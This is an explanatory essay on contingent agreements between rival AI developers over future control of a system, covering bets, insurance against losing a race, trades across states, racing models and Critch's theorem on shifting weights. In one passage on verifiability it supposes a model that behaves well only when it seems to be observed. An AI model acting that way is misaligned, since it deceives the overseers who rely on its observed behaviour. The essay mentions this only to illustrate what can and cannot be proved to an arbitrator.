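# Contingent agreements between AI developers over future control

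## What a contingent agreement between AI developers would be

A contingent agreement is one whose terms depend on which of several possible facts turns out to be true. With home insurance, for example, the insurer pays out only if something like a lightning strike damages the house. AI developers could in principle make similar agreements about control, meaning the right or power to decide how to build, use or share an AI system. For instance, two developers might agree that one will run a jointly built system if its safeguards fail a test, and that the other will run it if they pass.

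Rival developers might want a contingent agreement because much of their disagreement depends on unresolved questions of fact. Nobody knows whether current safety methods, the techniques developers use to keep a system doing what they intend, will work on much stronger systems. It is also unclear which developer, if any, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control whatever the others do. Two companies that disagree over either question may differ about the odds, about what they want, or both. Whether an agreement can help, and what it should contain, depends heavily on which of these is the case.

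The idea entered the AI literature in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI projects should start to collaborate early, while they still don't know who will benefit most. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, also notes a drawback, which is that few people recognise the project as important so early on. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, modelled mathematically two parties who build one machine together but hold different beliefs, and proved a theorem on how the machine must come to favour the party whose predictions prove better. In 2019 O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, collected legal tools that might keep an agreement workable when the parties sign it before advanced AI arrives and need it afterwards. Torges, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges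 for preventing AI conflict* (2021), argued that because today's developers can't yet tell whom a given arrangement will favour, they are better placed to agree than their more far-sighted successors, human or machine. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) concerns deals made before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that some deals benefit both sides only while the outcome is open, so the parties can only make them early.

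### Aster and Birch

Two hypothetical developers, Aster and Birch, plan to build one powerful system together. They are waiting for a test of whether current safety methods will work on the next generation of models. Aster thinks the methods have a 90% chance of failing, and Birch thinks they have a 10% chance. Each values full control of the system at 30, half of the control at 20, and none at 0. The numbers come from an example by Critch in which a robot must divide a cake between two people who expect different readings from its sensors. Half of the control is worth two thirds as much as full control, which would fit a company that cares most about being able to block the worst decisions.

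A state is one complete possible answer to the open question. In the example, the two states are that the methods fail and that they hold. A trigger is the event or finding that switches the agreement from one set of terms to another, which in the example is the test result. The trigger can fail to match the actual state. A badly designed test might indicate success when the methods in fact fail, and the contract would then give control to the wrong company.

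If Aster and Birch split control evenly, each gets 20 whatever the test result. Suppose instead that Aster takes full control if the methods fail and Birch takes it if they succeed. Aster thinks failure is 90% likely, so it expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Birch also expects 27, because it thinks success is 90% likely. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. The even split is not Pareto optimal, because both developers prefer the
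second arrangement.

A Pareto optimal contract can still be rejected. Critch points out that a machine serving only one party is also Pareto optimal, and the other party would not agree to build it. Each side will compare the contract with its outside option, which is what it can expect without an agreement or after walking away from one. If Birch believes that building alone is worth 28, it will reject a contract with an expected value of 27, however well that contract compares with an even split.

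The joint system is a simplification, and probably an optimistic one. Torges, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares it with separate systems designed to be compatible. Torges thinks a single system would be better for the world, partly because it seems harder to back out of, but knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem. Partners in ventures like CERN and Concorde mostly wanted to share the cost. Rivals with a coordination problem have tended to agree on common standards and stay separate. Aster and Birch could do the same and still bargain over control, for example over a right to delay each other's releases.

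Both companies have reason to sign the deal only before the result is known. At that point, each expects 27. Afterwards, one holds 30 and the other holds 0. If the methods fail and the companies have signed nothing, Aster would still sign, because the deal now gives it full control for certain, but Birch has no reason to accept. Birch would have signed to gain control if the methods held, which can no longer happen. Economists use *ex ante* for the position before the fact is known and *ex post* for the position after. Forethought makes the same point with the house and the lightning, where the owner and the insurer can improve each other's prospects only before the strike.

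### What can go into the contract

The ideal contingent agreement is a complete contract. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, defines this as a contract into which the parties have written everything that can ever happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, add that it must be enforceable. They consider the case of a person who hires another to act for them, where a complete contract specifies the reward for every action in every state.

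A complete contract between Aster and Birch would need far more than a line for "fail" and a line for "hold". It would also have to settle who runs the system if the test is inconclusive, if a third company buys Birch, if a government takes the project over, or if a new training method makes the test irrelevant. No real contract is complete. People fail to think of some events, decide that others would take too much work to draft for, and describe still others in words that turn out to be ambiguous. Tirole (1999) observed that economists had no clear definition of incomplete contracting, though they could recognize a case of it. Here, an incomplete contract means one that does not settle what happens in every state that matters.

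O'Keefe separates three kinds of ignorance that make contingent agreements hard to write. A coin toss is uncertain, but everyone knows it will land on heads or tails. A roll of a hidden die with an unknown number of sides is also indeterminate, because nobody can list the possible results. A traveller who is certain to go to Uzbekistan but has never been there faces something unfamiliar. A pass-or-fail safety test is close to the coin toss, so lawyers can write terms for each result without much trouble. What AI systems will be doing ten years after the test is more like the roll of the die, because nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

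Even a state that both companies have foreseen may be useless as a trigger if it cannot be observed or verified. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to whoever enforces the agreement, such as a court or an arbitrator. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list both problems among the reasons contracts have gaps. O'Keefe gives examples from the legal scholar Richard Craswell. Only the customer can see that their own tastes have changed, while a seller's lost opportunities may be obvious to both sides of a deal but impossible for a judge to measure.

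For example, engineers at Aster and at Birch may all become convinced, after months of daily use, that a model behaves well only when it seems to be under observation. They have observed this themselves, but an arbitrator who has never had access to the model and hears Birch's lawyers dispute every anecdote may be unable to confirm it. A score on a test that an agreed outside examiner ran under agreed conditions is much easier to prove, although it may be a poorer guide to what the companies wanted to know.

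Some business contracts already make control depend on which state occurs. Hart describes a study by the economists Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of contracts between venture capitalists and start-ups in information technology, software and telecommunications. The contracts often tied voting rights or control of the board to verifiable measures of financial performance. If earnings before interest and taxes fell below a set level, the investor might gain control of the board, and if the company did very well, the investor gave up most of its control rights. Control moved because a particular state had occurred, not because the founder had missed a payment. So the general form of the Aster and Birch deal already works between private parties when a court can enforce it. But those parties could use company accounts to verify earnings, and it is much harder to verify whether safety methods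 "hold".

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Developers have at least three reasons to sign a contingent agreement besides making a bet like the one between Aster and Birch, and each requires a different contract.

In the easiest case, the parties disagree only about how likely a fact is, and would want the same thing once they knew it. Suppose both companies would shelve the system if the safety methods failed and release it if they held. Today Aster wants to shelve it and Birch wants to release it, but only because Aster puts the chance of failure at 90% and Birch puts it at 10%. They can agree to run a test and act on the result. Neither will regret the decision once the result is known, and neither has to give the other any control. They may still argue over how to design the test and who bears the cost of waiting for it.

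A trade across states is possible when each party cares more about control in a different state, even if they agree on the odds. Suppose both companies now put the chance that the methods fail at 50%. Aster mainly wants to prevent accidents, so full control is worth 30 to it if the methods fail and 10 if they hold. Birch mainly wants to sell products, so full control is worth 10 to it if they fail and 30 if they hold. If half of the control is again worth two thirds of the whole, an even split gives each company an expected value of about 13.3. Giving each full control in the state it cares more about raises that to 15. Forethought describes deals of this kind between individuals. In one example, a person who would find resources far more useful if a certain moral view proved correct trades with someone who has no such preference.

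The original example is a bet. Control is worth the same to each company in both states, and the companies disagree about which state will occur. With these values, a company prefers the bet to an even split only if it gives its own winning state a probability above two thirds, and both companies do. The disagreement also has to persist when each party knows what the other believes, as Critch assumes it does. If Birch suspected that Aster's 90% rested on experiments Birch had not seen, it would revise its own 10% and might no longer want the bet. Each company expects 27 from the bet and is better off by its own estimate of the odds, but the two estimates can't both be right. The expected gains add up to 54, while the bet delivers 30 in total whichever way the test goes and the even split delivers 40.

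Finally, the parties may agree on the odds without knowing who will win. Suppose Aster and Birch drop the joint system and race, and both believe that each has a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to each of them. A promise that the winner will hand half of the control to the loser is worth 20 to each, and acts as mutual insurance. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) recommend something like it because nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, and because an extra unit of wealth or power matters less to most people the more they already have. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives. Forethought's leading example has the same structure, with the United States and China in place of the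 companies, and Forethought stresses that none of its deals requires the parties to disagree about the odds.

The most important distinction is between the bet and the insurance, because the bet leaves one company with everything while the insurance leaves each with half. Aster and Birch have the same values in both cases (30, 20 and 0), and only their beliefs differ. A negotiator who knew what each company wanted, but not what it expected to happen, could easily draft the wrong contract.

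Learning the fact settles the dispute only in the first of these cases, where both companies would shelve a failed system and release a sound one. Suppose the methods in the bet fail and Birch fully accepts the result. Birch has moved from 10% to near certainty, but it and Aster each still value full control at 30 and none at 0, so they disagree as much as ever about who should run the system. The same is true of a company that wants to publish its models for anyone to use and a rival that wants to keep them closed, if neither would change its view whatever the tests showed. Asking both companies before the test what they would want under each result could show which kind of dispute they have. If their answers match, they need little more than a good test and the patience to wait for it. Otherwise, they will have to bargain over the terms for each result, and the test can then determine which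 terms apply.

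## What both sides gain by agreeing before the outcome is known

Aster and Birch can gain by promising to share control after a race, even if they agree on the odds. The gain depends on how much each minds losing, and most of it can disappear well before anyone has won.

### Insurance against losing

Forethought calculates the gain for the United States and China, but the same arithmetic applies to two companies. In its model, one country gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other falls back to 1. Both countries put the probability of a US win at p. Each country's utility, a measure of how much it values an outcome, is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0.

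Without a deal, the expected utility of the United States is 4p, and China's is 4(1 − p). To turn these into resources, Forethought uses the certainty equivalent, which here is the guaranteed amount that a country values exactly as much as taking its chances in the race. A guaranteed C units has a utility of log C. Setting this equal to 4p gives C = 10^(4p) for the United States, and the same step gives 10^(4(1 − p)) for China. At even odds, both come to 100. Each country would swap a 50% chance of 10,000 units for anything above a guaranteed 100, so 200 units are enough to buy both of them out of the race. The other 9,800 are the surplus, which they can divide however they like:

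surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the US wins | US certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries prefer an even split to the race when p is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, there is still some deal both would accept, but the terms become increasingly lopsided. At 99%, the United States would want at least 91% of everything.

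The surplus also tends to shrink as news arrives. If both countries interpret the same evidence correctly, the average of their possible future estimates of p equals today's estimate, because they would already have adjusted for any change they expected. Suppose p is 90%, and a test next month will move it to either 99% or 81%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be either 879 or 8,256, an average of about 4,570, which is well below today's 6,016.

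This result holds for any two risk-averse parties, not only those with logarithmic utility, even if they are risk-averse to different degrees. A party is risk-averse if each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. Without a deal, its expected utility rises in a straight line with its chance of winning, because it is an average of the utilities of winning and losing, weighted by the odds. But each equal step up in utility takes more resources than the last, so its certainty equivalent rises ever more steeply. The surplus is a fixed total minus the two parties' certainty equivalents, so its curve bends downwards on both sides of even odds. A move towards even odds therefore adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them removes.

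News can destroy a chance to share risk, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect after an early example in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971). *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) showed that better information can make everyone in a market for risk worse off when their combined demand matches that of one imaginary owner of all the wealth. Aster and Birch still need the result of a safety test to decide what to release, so they should sign first and run the test afterwards.

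The side that is ahead may prefer to wait. Suppose the United States has its 90% chance, and the two countries will split the surplus evenly whenever they sign. Signing today gives the United States 6,989 units. If it waits for next month's test, it will get either 5,866 or 9,560, and it values that gamble at about 7,490. China gets 3,011 by signing today and values waiting at only about 1,350, so it can offer the United States better terms to sign early. Both would prefer a split of 8,000 to 2,000 today to waiting. Forethought generalizes this argument and concludes that both sides should prefer to deal early whatever the odds. This assumes that both sides know the same odds. A leader that privately believes it is further ahead than its rival thinks may reject an offer that everyone else considers generous.

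### Who is risk-averse about control?

The gain from agreeing early disappears if both countries value resources in proportion to the amount. Each country's certainty equivalent for the race is then its average payoff, which is 5,000.5 units at even odds. The two certainty equivalents add up to 10,001 units whatever the odds, which is also the total payoff from the race, so a deal cannot make both countries better off.

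If only one side is indifferent to risk, it can sell insurance to the other. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if the economy grows enormously and 10 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Annie cares only about her average, while Bob has logarithmic utility and so is averse to risk. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in the good case, and she agrees to pay him 8 in the bad one. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls from 55 to 44, but he now has 70 or 18, and his certainty equivalent (the guaranteed amount he would value as much as the gamble) rises from 31.6 to 35.5.

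A party can also be worse off sharing than racing. If Aster thought half the control was worth only 10, perhaps because two companies with equal votes would never agree, it would prefer an even chance of winning 30.

For ordinary commercial stakes, a company is probably close to the proportional case. Its shareholders can spread their money over many firms, so they mostly want each one to maximise its average profit. Economists who study AI races usually assume this, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The assumption is less convincing when a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, because holding other shares doesn't protect shareholders if the winner can take control of everything those shares represent.

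It is harder to tell how much founders would gain. One who worries about their own wealth and safety has a lot to gain from insurance. But one who wants resources to help as many people as possible may value them almost in proportion to their amount, because ten times the resources might help ten times as many people. Forethought points out that impartial values tend to work this way. So a developer with very ambitious moral aims could be one of the hardest to interest in a power-sharing deal, at least if it trusts itself to pursue those aims well.

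The logarithmic model seems most plausible for states, since a government usually cares more about not being dominated than about dominating. However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, argue that it makes little sense to treat a race between states for AI as bargaining over shares of a prize. They quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". If they are right, nobody can offer the even split that is so attractive in Forethought's model.

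### Trading control between states

Parties who don't mind risk can still gain from a trade across states. In Forethought's example, Ava and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that a certain moral view is correct. Ava thinks each unit of resources does 100 times as much good if the view is correct. Ben values resources the same either way. Each will own 50 units in both states.

Without a trade, Ava expects an impact of 0.1 × 100 × 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 545, and Ben expects 50. The view is nine times as likely to be wrong as right, so at fair odds, Ben's 50 units if it is right are worth about 5.6 units if it is wrong. Ava offers 6, and Ben accepts. She now has 100 units if the view is right and 44 if it is wrong, so she expects 0.1 × 100 × 100 + 0.9 × 44, or about 1,040. Ben has nothing if the view is right and 56 units if it is wrong, so he expects 0.9 × 56 = 50.4. The trade almost doubles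 Ava's expected impact and slightly increases Ben's.

Ava can't do much better with Ben as her only partner, because she has already bought everything he owns in the state she cares more about. In a large market, she could sell the rest of her holdings in the likely state. Each unit there would buy nine in the unlikely state, so she would end up with 500 units if the moral view is correct and none if it isn't. Her expected impact would be 5,000, about 9.2 times what she started with. In general, the multiple is m/(qm + 1 − q), where q is the probability of the state and m is how many times more she values resources in it. The multiple stays below 1/q, which is 10 here, however large m gets, because caring more about a state doesn't give Ava more to sell, and the exchange rate depends on how likely the state is.

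This makes the trade less valuable for AI developers than for Ava. Only a few companies build the strongest systems, so each would have few partners to buy from. And if a state has a 50% chance of occurring, trading can at most double a company's expected value, even in a large market. The trade between Aster and Birch, for instance, raised each company's expected value only from 13.3 to 15. A philanthropist who expects money to do most good if AI advances quickly can more easily buy call options on AI companies, which pay off when their shares rise, without negotiating with anyone who has the opposite need.

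### Less reason to race

The deals discussed so far only move resources around, but a race can also destroy what the racers are competing for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this concern in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later papers extend their model.

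In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

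Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, because the winning system works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case lowering safety raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1.

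When Aster and Birch race with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they agree in advance that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize, then losing is worth half as much as winning when the system works. This is equivalent to cutting enmity to 0.5, which leads both companies to choose full safety. Without the deal, each company has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance that its system then works, so it expects 0.25 of the prize. With the deal, it expects 0.5, so signing is worthwhile even for a company that isn't risk-averse.

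Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a contract to the model, a windfall clause under which the winner gives a share of any enormous profits to good causes. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Donating makes winning less valuable, just as paying the loser does. In their main example, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, a firm gains by pledging its entire windfall as long as it considers the donation no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. They find that a more dangerous race usually gives firms more reason to sign.

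In Bova and colleagues' model, firms often find it easier to agree after they learn each other's capabilities, which complicates the case for agreeing early. Once firms know who is ahead, an agreement loses its value as insurance, but a leader that is only slightly ahead still has a reason to agree. It would have to take serious risks to keep its lead, and would rather give away part of the prize. Only a leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe without losing its lead has nothing to gain from an agreement.

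### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when companies know each other's capabilities. In the example above, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Sharing a third of the prize lowers it only to 42%, because companies that know they are nearly level still have a strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the team with the highest score could lose through bad luck. In their version, publishing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, publishing tends to help, since teams that discover a wide gap compete less. The case for signing before anyone knows who is ahead is therefore weaker if luck plays a large part in AI research.

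*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to estimating the effect of a smaller prize. In its model, three developers choose what share of their computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. When the winner's prize is half of the industry's final value, developers devote 50% of their computing power to this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Reducing the prize to a quarter of that value lowers these figures to about 8% and 48.7%. A limit on research that binds every developer lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. In this model, a smaller prize is therefore useful as a supplement to such a limit but would be a poor replacement for it.

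These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and adjusted the model so that developers would race at the assumed speed. Starting from 25% instead, Gan attributes less than half of the extra risk from racing to competition for the prize, and more to each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. The model still shows why agreements on safety procedures alone may not slow anyone down. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit their speed or reduce the winner's prize, so in Gan's model they continue to race.

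Firms may sometimes hold back without a contract. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can watch each other's progress and change speed at any time. Both race when the risk of disaster is low, but when it is high, both can hold back out of self-interest, and racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. An agreement might do the most good for the least effort here, because it only has to move both firms from racing to restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

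*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win. This makes having no deal worse for everyone, which should make a deal easier to accept. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the model also implies that when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds an effect in the same direction, but a modest one. If one of three developers almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety benefit of a common rule.

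*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that firms may also wait too long to deploy, rather than race, because they hope to learn from a rival that deploys first. Sharing the prize could make that delay worse, since it reduces the reward for going first.

These are all models, and people may not behave as they predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people, who played in pairs and repeatedly chose between slow, safe progress and faster progress that risked a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Players' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks,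 but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and its statistical significance depended on which other variables the researchers included. The researchers never varied the prize, so the experiment can't show whether sharing it would help. It does suggest that Aster would respond strongly to seeing Birch cut corners, whatever the contract promised the loser.

### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

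The main objection to early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they are wise enough to make them. Forethought distinguishes this from ordinary regret. Whoever pays out under a fair insurance contract will wish they hadn't signed it, but that is no argument against insurance. The worry is that a party will later see that its reasoning was poor even given what it knew at the time. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

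AI developers have better lawyers than the voucher holders did, but they may not understand what they would be selling much better, because nobody has ever controlled a system that could outcompete every government and company. But refusing to sign doesn't give Aster and Birch time to become wiser, because without an agreement the race will determine who has control, and the loser's later wisdom won't matter much. The objection is also weaker against insurance than against a trade across states. An even split leaves both companies with enough power to reconsider, whereas Ben has nothing left in the state where Ava's moral view is correct, so he couldn't act on that view if he came to share it.

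Forethought's claim that voluntary deals hurt nobody else is harder to defend. When two companies or countries divide the future between them, everyone else has reason to object, even if the negotiators understood the terms well.

To limit the damage from bad deals, Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This cap would reduce the benefits of some deals much more than others. In the model of the United States and China, a winner that gives up 1,000 of its 10,000 units leaves the loser with 1,001. At even odds, this raises each country's certainty equivalent from 100 to about 3,000, compared with 5,000 for an even split. The cap keeps more than half of the gain because the first units matter most to a loser with almost nothing. Ava would lose most of her gain. If Ben could sell her only a tenth of his holdings,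 her expected impact would rise from 545 to about 594, instead of to 1,040. If Aster and Birch could share only a tenth of the prize, the chance of disaster in their race would fall from 50% to 44%, whereas sharing a third would eliminate it.

Another safeguard is a rule that voids a deal if it later turns out that one side badly misjudged the terms, given what it could have known. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, but only in fairly extreme cases. Forethought would allow broader grounds, perhaps with an agreed AI model as the judge. But a winner who has to hand over half of everything has a strong incentive to call the deal a mistake. If both countries expect a 50% chance that the winner will get out of an even split, the certainty equivalent of the deal drops from 5,000 to about 700. The rule therefore has to be strict enough that a side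 can't escape the deal just because it won.

Expiry dates on agreements limit how long a mistake can last, but they give both sides a reason to race for a stronger position before renewal. Forethought also considers letting people sign only if they can show they understand the stakes, but concedes that it would be hard to agree on the test. People already disagree about how much understanding to require before organ donation or euthanasia.

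A reader's reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's short version of the argument, proposes that the United States and China instead agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus on how to do it safely, if they are willing to cooperate at all. This would give both countries time to work out what they are bargaining over. But either could still lose once development resumed, and evidence about who was likely to win would keep emerging during the pause. If they also want protection against losing, they should agree on how to share the prize before the pause begins.

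## Agreements as bets when developers disagree about the facts

Unlike insurance and trades across states, which can benefit developers who agree about the odds, the original deal between Aster and Birch depends on the gap between their estimates of the chance of failure, 90% and 10%. If both settled on 50%, the deal would be worth 15 to each, less than the 20 from an even split. Critch's theorem explains why parties who keep such a disagreement will tend to build a bet on it into any machine they own together.

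### Critch's theorem

In Critch's model, two parties choose a policy for a machine before they switch it on. A policy gives the machine's next action, or the odds of each action, for every history of observations and actions. The parties agree on what the machine can do, what its sensors can report and how many steps it will run for, but they can disagree about how the world works and want different things. Each knows the policy and the other's beliefs, and neither wants to revise its own beliefs any further.

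The first step is a lemma about which policies are Pareto optimal. Give Aster a weight w between 0 and 1, and give Birch the remaining 1 − w. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some w, it makes this sum as large as possible:

w × (value Aster expects) + (1 − w) × (value Birch expects)

Each company calculates its expected value from its own beliefs. To see why the lemma holds, plot every policy as a point on a graph, with Aster's expected value on one axis and Birch's on the other. The machine can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between any two policies, so every point on the straight line between them is also available. The available points therefore form a polygon without dents. For any point on its upper right edge, there is a straight line that touches the polygon there and has no available point beyond it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Conversely,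 if a policy maximises the sum, no other policy can be better for both companies, because it would have a larger sum. (If one weight is zero, the machine also has to break ties in favour of the company without any weight.)

The next step is to work out what such a policy does once the test result is in. With equal weights, the sum for Aster and Birch is:

0.5 × [0.9 × (Aster's value after a fail) + 0.1 × (Aster's value after a pass)] + 0.5 × [0.1 × (Birch's value after a fail) + 0.9 × (Birch's value after a pass)]

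Grouping the same terms by test result gives:

[0.45 × (Aster's value after a fail) + 0.05 × (Birch's value after a fail)] + [0.05 × (Aster's value after a pass) + 0.45 × (Birch's value after a pass)]

The machine will have the result when it acts, so it can maximise each bracket separately. After a fail, full control for Aster scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, an even split scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and full control for Birch scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the machine gives Aster full control. After a pass, it gives Birch full control by the same calculation. Each company values this deal at 27 before the result is known.

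The general proof has the same structure. A company's expected value is a sum over everything the machine might observe, in which the company multiplies the probability of each series of observations by the value it would then expect. Grouping the terms by observation leaves each company's weight multiplied by the probability that it gave to what the machine has actually observed. At each step, the machine therefore picks the action that maximises:

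w × P(Aster) × V(Aster) + (1 − w) × P(Birch) × V(Birch)

P is the probability each company assigned in advance to the observations so far, given the actions the machine took. V is the value each company now expects from the action, according to its own updated beliefs. When there are several decisions, the parties solve the last one first and work backwards, which is why Critch calls the result a recursion. The probabilities of the machine's actions are the same in both companies' sums, so they cancel out.

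*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a shorter proof based on an imaginary coin. With probability w, the coin puts the machine in a world that works as Aster believes and where Aster's aims are right. Otherwise, it puts the machine in the corresponding world for Birch. A machine that is uncertain how the coin landed updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and the results are exactly the shifting weights. The coin is only a mathematical device. After a failed test, the machine gives Aster's aims more weight, even though the failure is evidence that Aster forecasts well, not that its aims are better.

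### Fixed weights and shifting weights

The natural alternative is to fix the weights permanently. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that this is the right approach when everyone knows the probabilities. As Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) explain in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, his theorem assumes that each person and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and that the group respects unanimous preferences. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Critch's result includes this as a special case. If Aster and Birch have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their weights never changes.

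When the companies hold different beliefs, fixed weights can't produce the deal worth 27 to each. Suppose the machine always gives Aster's value a weight of r and Birch's a weight of 1 − r. Whatever the test result, it compares 30r for giving Aster full control, 20 for an even split and 30(1 − r) for giving Birch full control. It gives Aster full control if r is above two thirds, gives Birch full control if r is below one third, and splits control evenly if r is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the machine could use the test result to choose between them, but one company would still expect no more than 20.

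The starting weights matter less when the weights can shift. Any starting weight for Aster between about 18% and 82% leads to the same deal, because a single test multiplies the ratio of the weights by nine. Negotiating Aster's starting weight up from 40% to 60%, for example, would not change who gets control after the test.

If the machine redivides control after each of several tests, the weights can move back and forth. Suppose Aster gives each test a 90% chance of failing, Birch gives it a 10% chance, and neither changes its odds as results come in.

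| Results so far | Probability Aster gave | Probability Birch gave | Weights, Aster to Birch | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50:50 | Even split |
| Fail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90:10 | Aster |
| Fail, pass | 0.09 | 0.09 | 50:50 | Even split |
| Fail, fail | 0.81 | 0.01 | 99:1 | Aster |
| Fail, pass, pass | 0.009 | 0.081 | 10:90 | Birch |

More realistically, Birch would learn from a failure. If Birch had said from the start that one failed test would raise its estimated chance of another to 50%, it would have given two failures a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The weights would then be 94:6 instead of 99:1. A company is better protected if the odds written into the deal reflect how it would revise its estimates as results come in. The weights depend only on what the machine observes, so a misleading test shifts control as much as an accurate one.

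Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small version of such a machine. It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake, and its two owners want it to reach different goals. The first owner believes that every move succeeds, while the second believes that the machine slips to a neighbouring square on one move in five.

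When every move succeeded, the machine initially headed for the second owner's goal. Each success multiplied the second owner's weight relative to the first's by 0.8, and after eight successes the machine turned towards the first owner's goal. When Desai and colleagues put the same machine on slippery ice, it slipped on its first move. The first owner had given a slip zero probability, so that owner's weight fell to zero and could never recover. Developers negotiating such a deal should therefore avoid claiming certainty.

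Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point along the route to estimate what the losing owner would expect from then on. On the reliable ice, the second owner stayed optimistic until the machine changed direction, when its expectations collapsed. On the slippery ice, the first owner knew after one move that it had lost. The grid is far too simple to support many conclusions about companies, but the losing owner may get very little warning.

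### Would the companies still disagree after talking?

The theorem assumes that Aster and Birch know each other's odds and still disagree. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that this is impossible under two conditions, which *Disagreement and Learning in a Dynamic Contracting Model* (Adrian and Westerfield, 2006) sets out. The parties must have the same probabilities before either sees private evidence (a common prior), and both must update by Bayes' rule. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's, knows that the other knows its own, and so on, the estimates must be equal.

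*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives an example of how much people can learn from each other's estimates alone. An urn contains black and white balls, with, say, one in ten white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white knows that the number is even only if the other person also drew white, and so says 10%. If both say 10%, each can infer that the other drew white, and both estimates rise to 100%.

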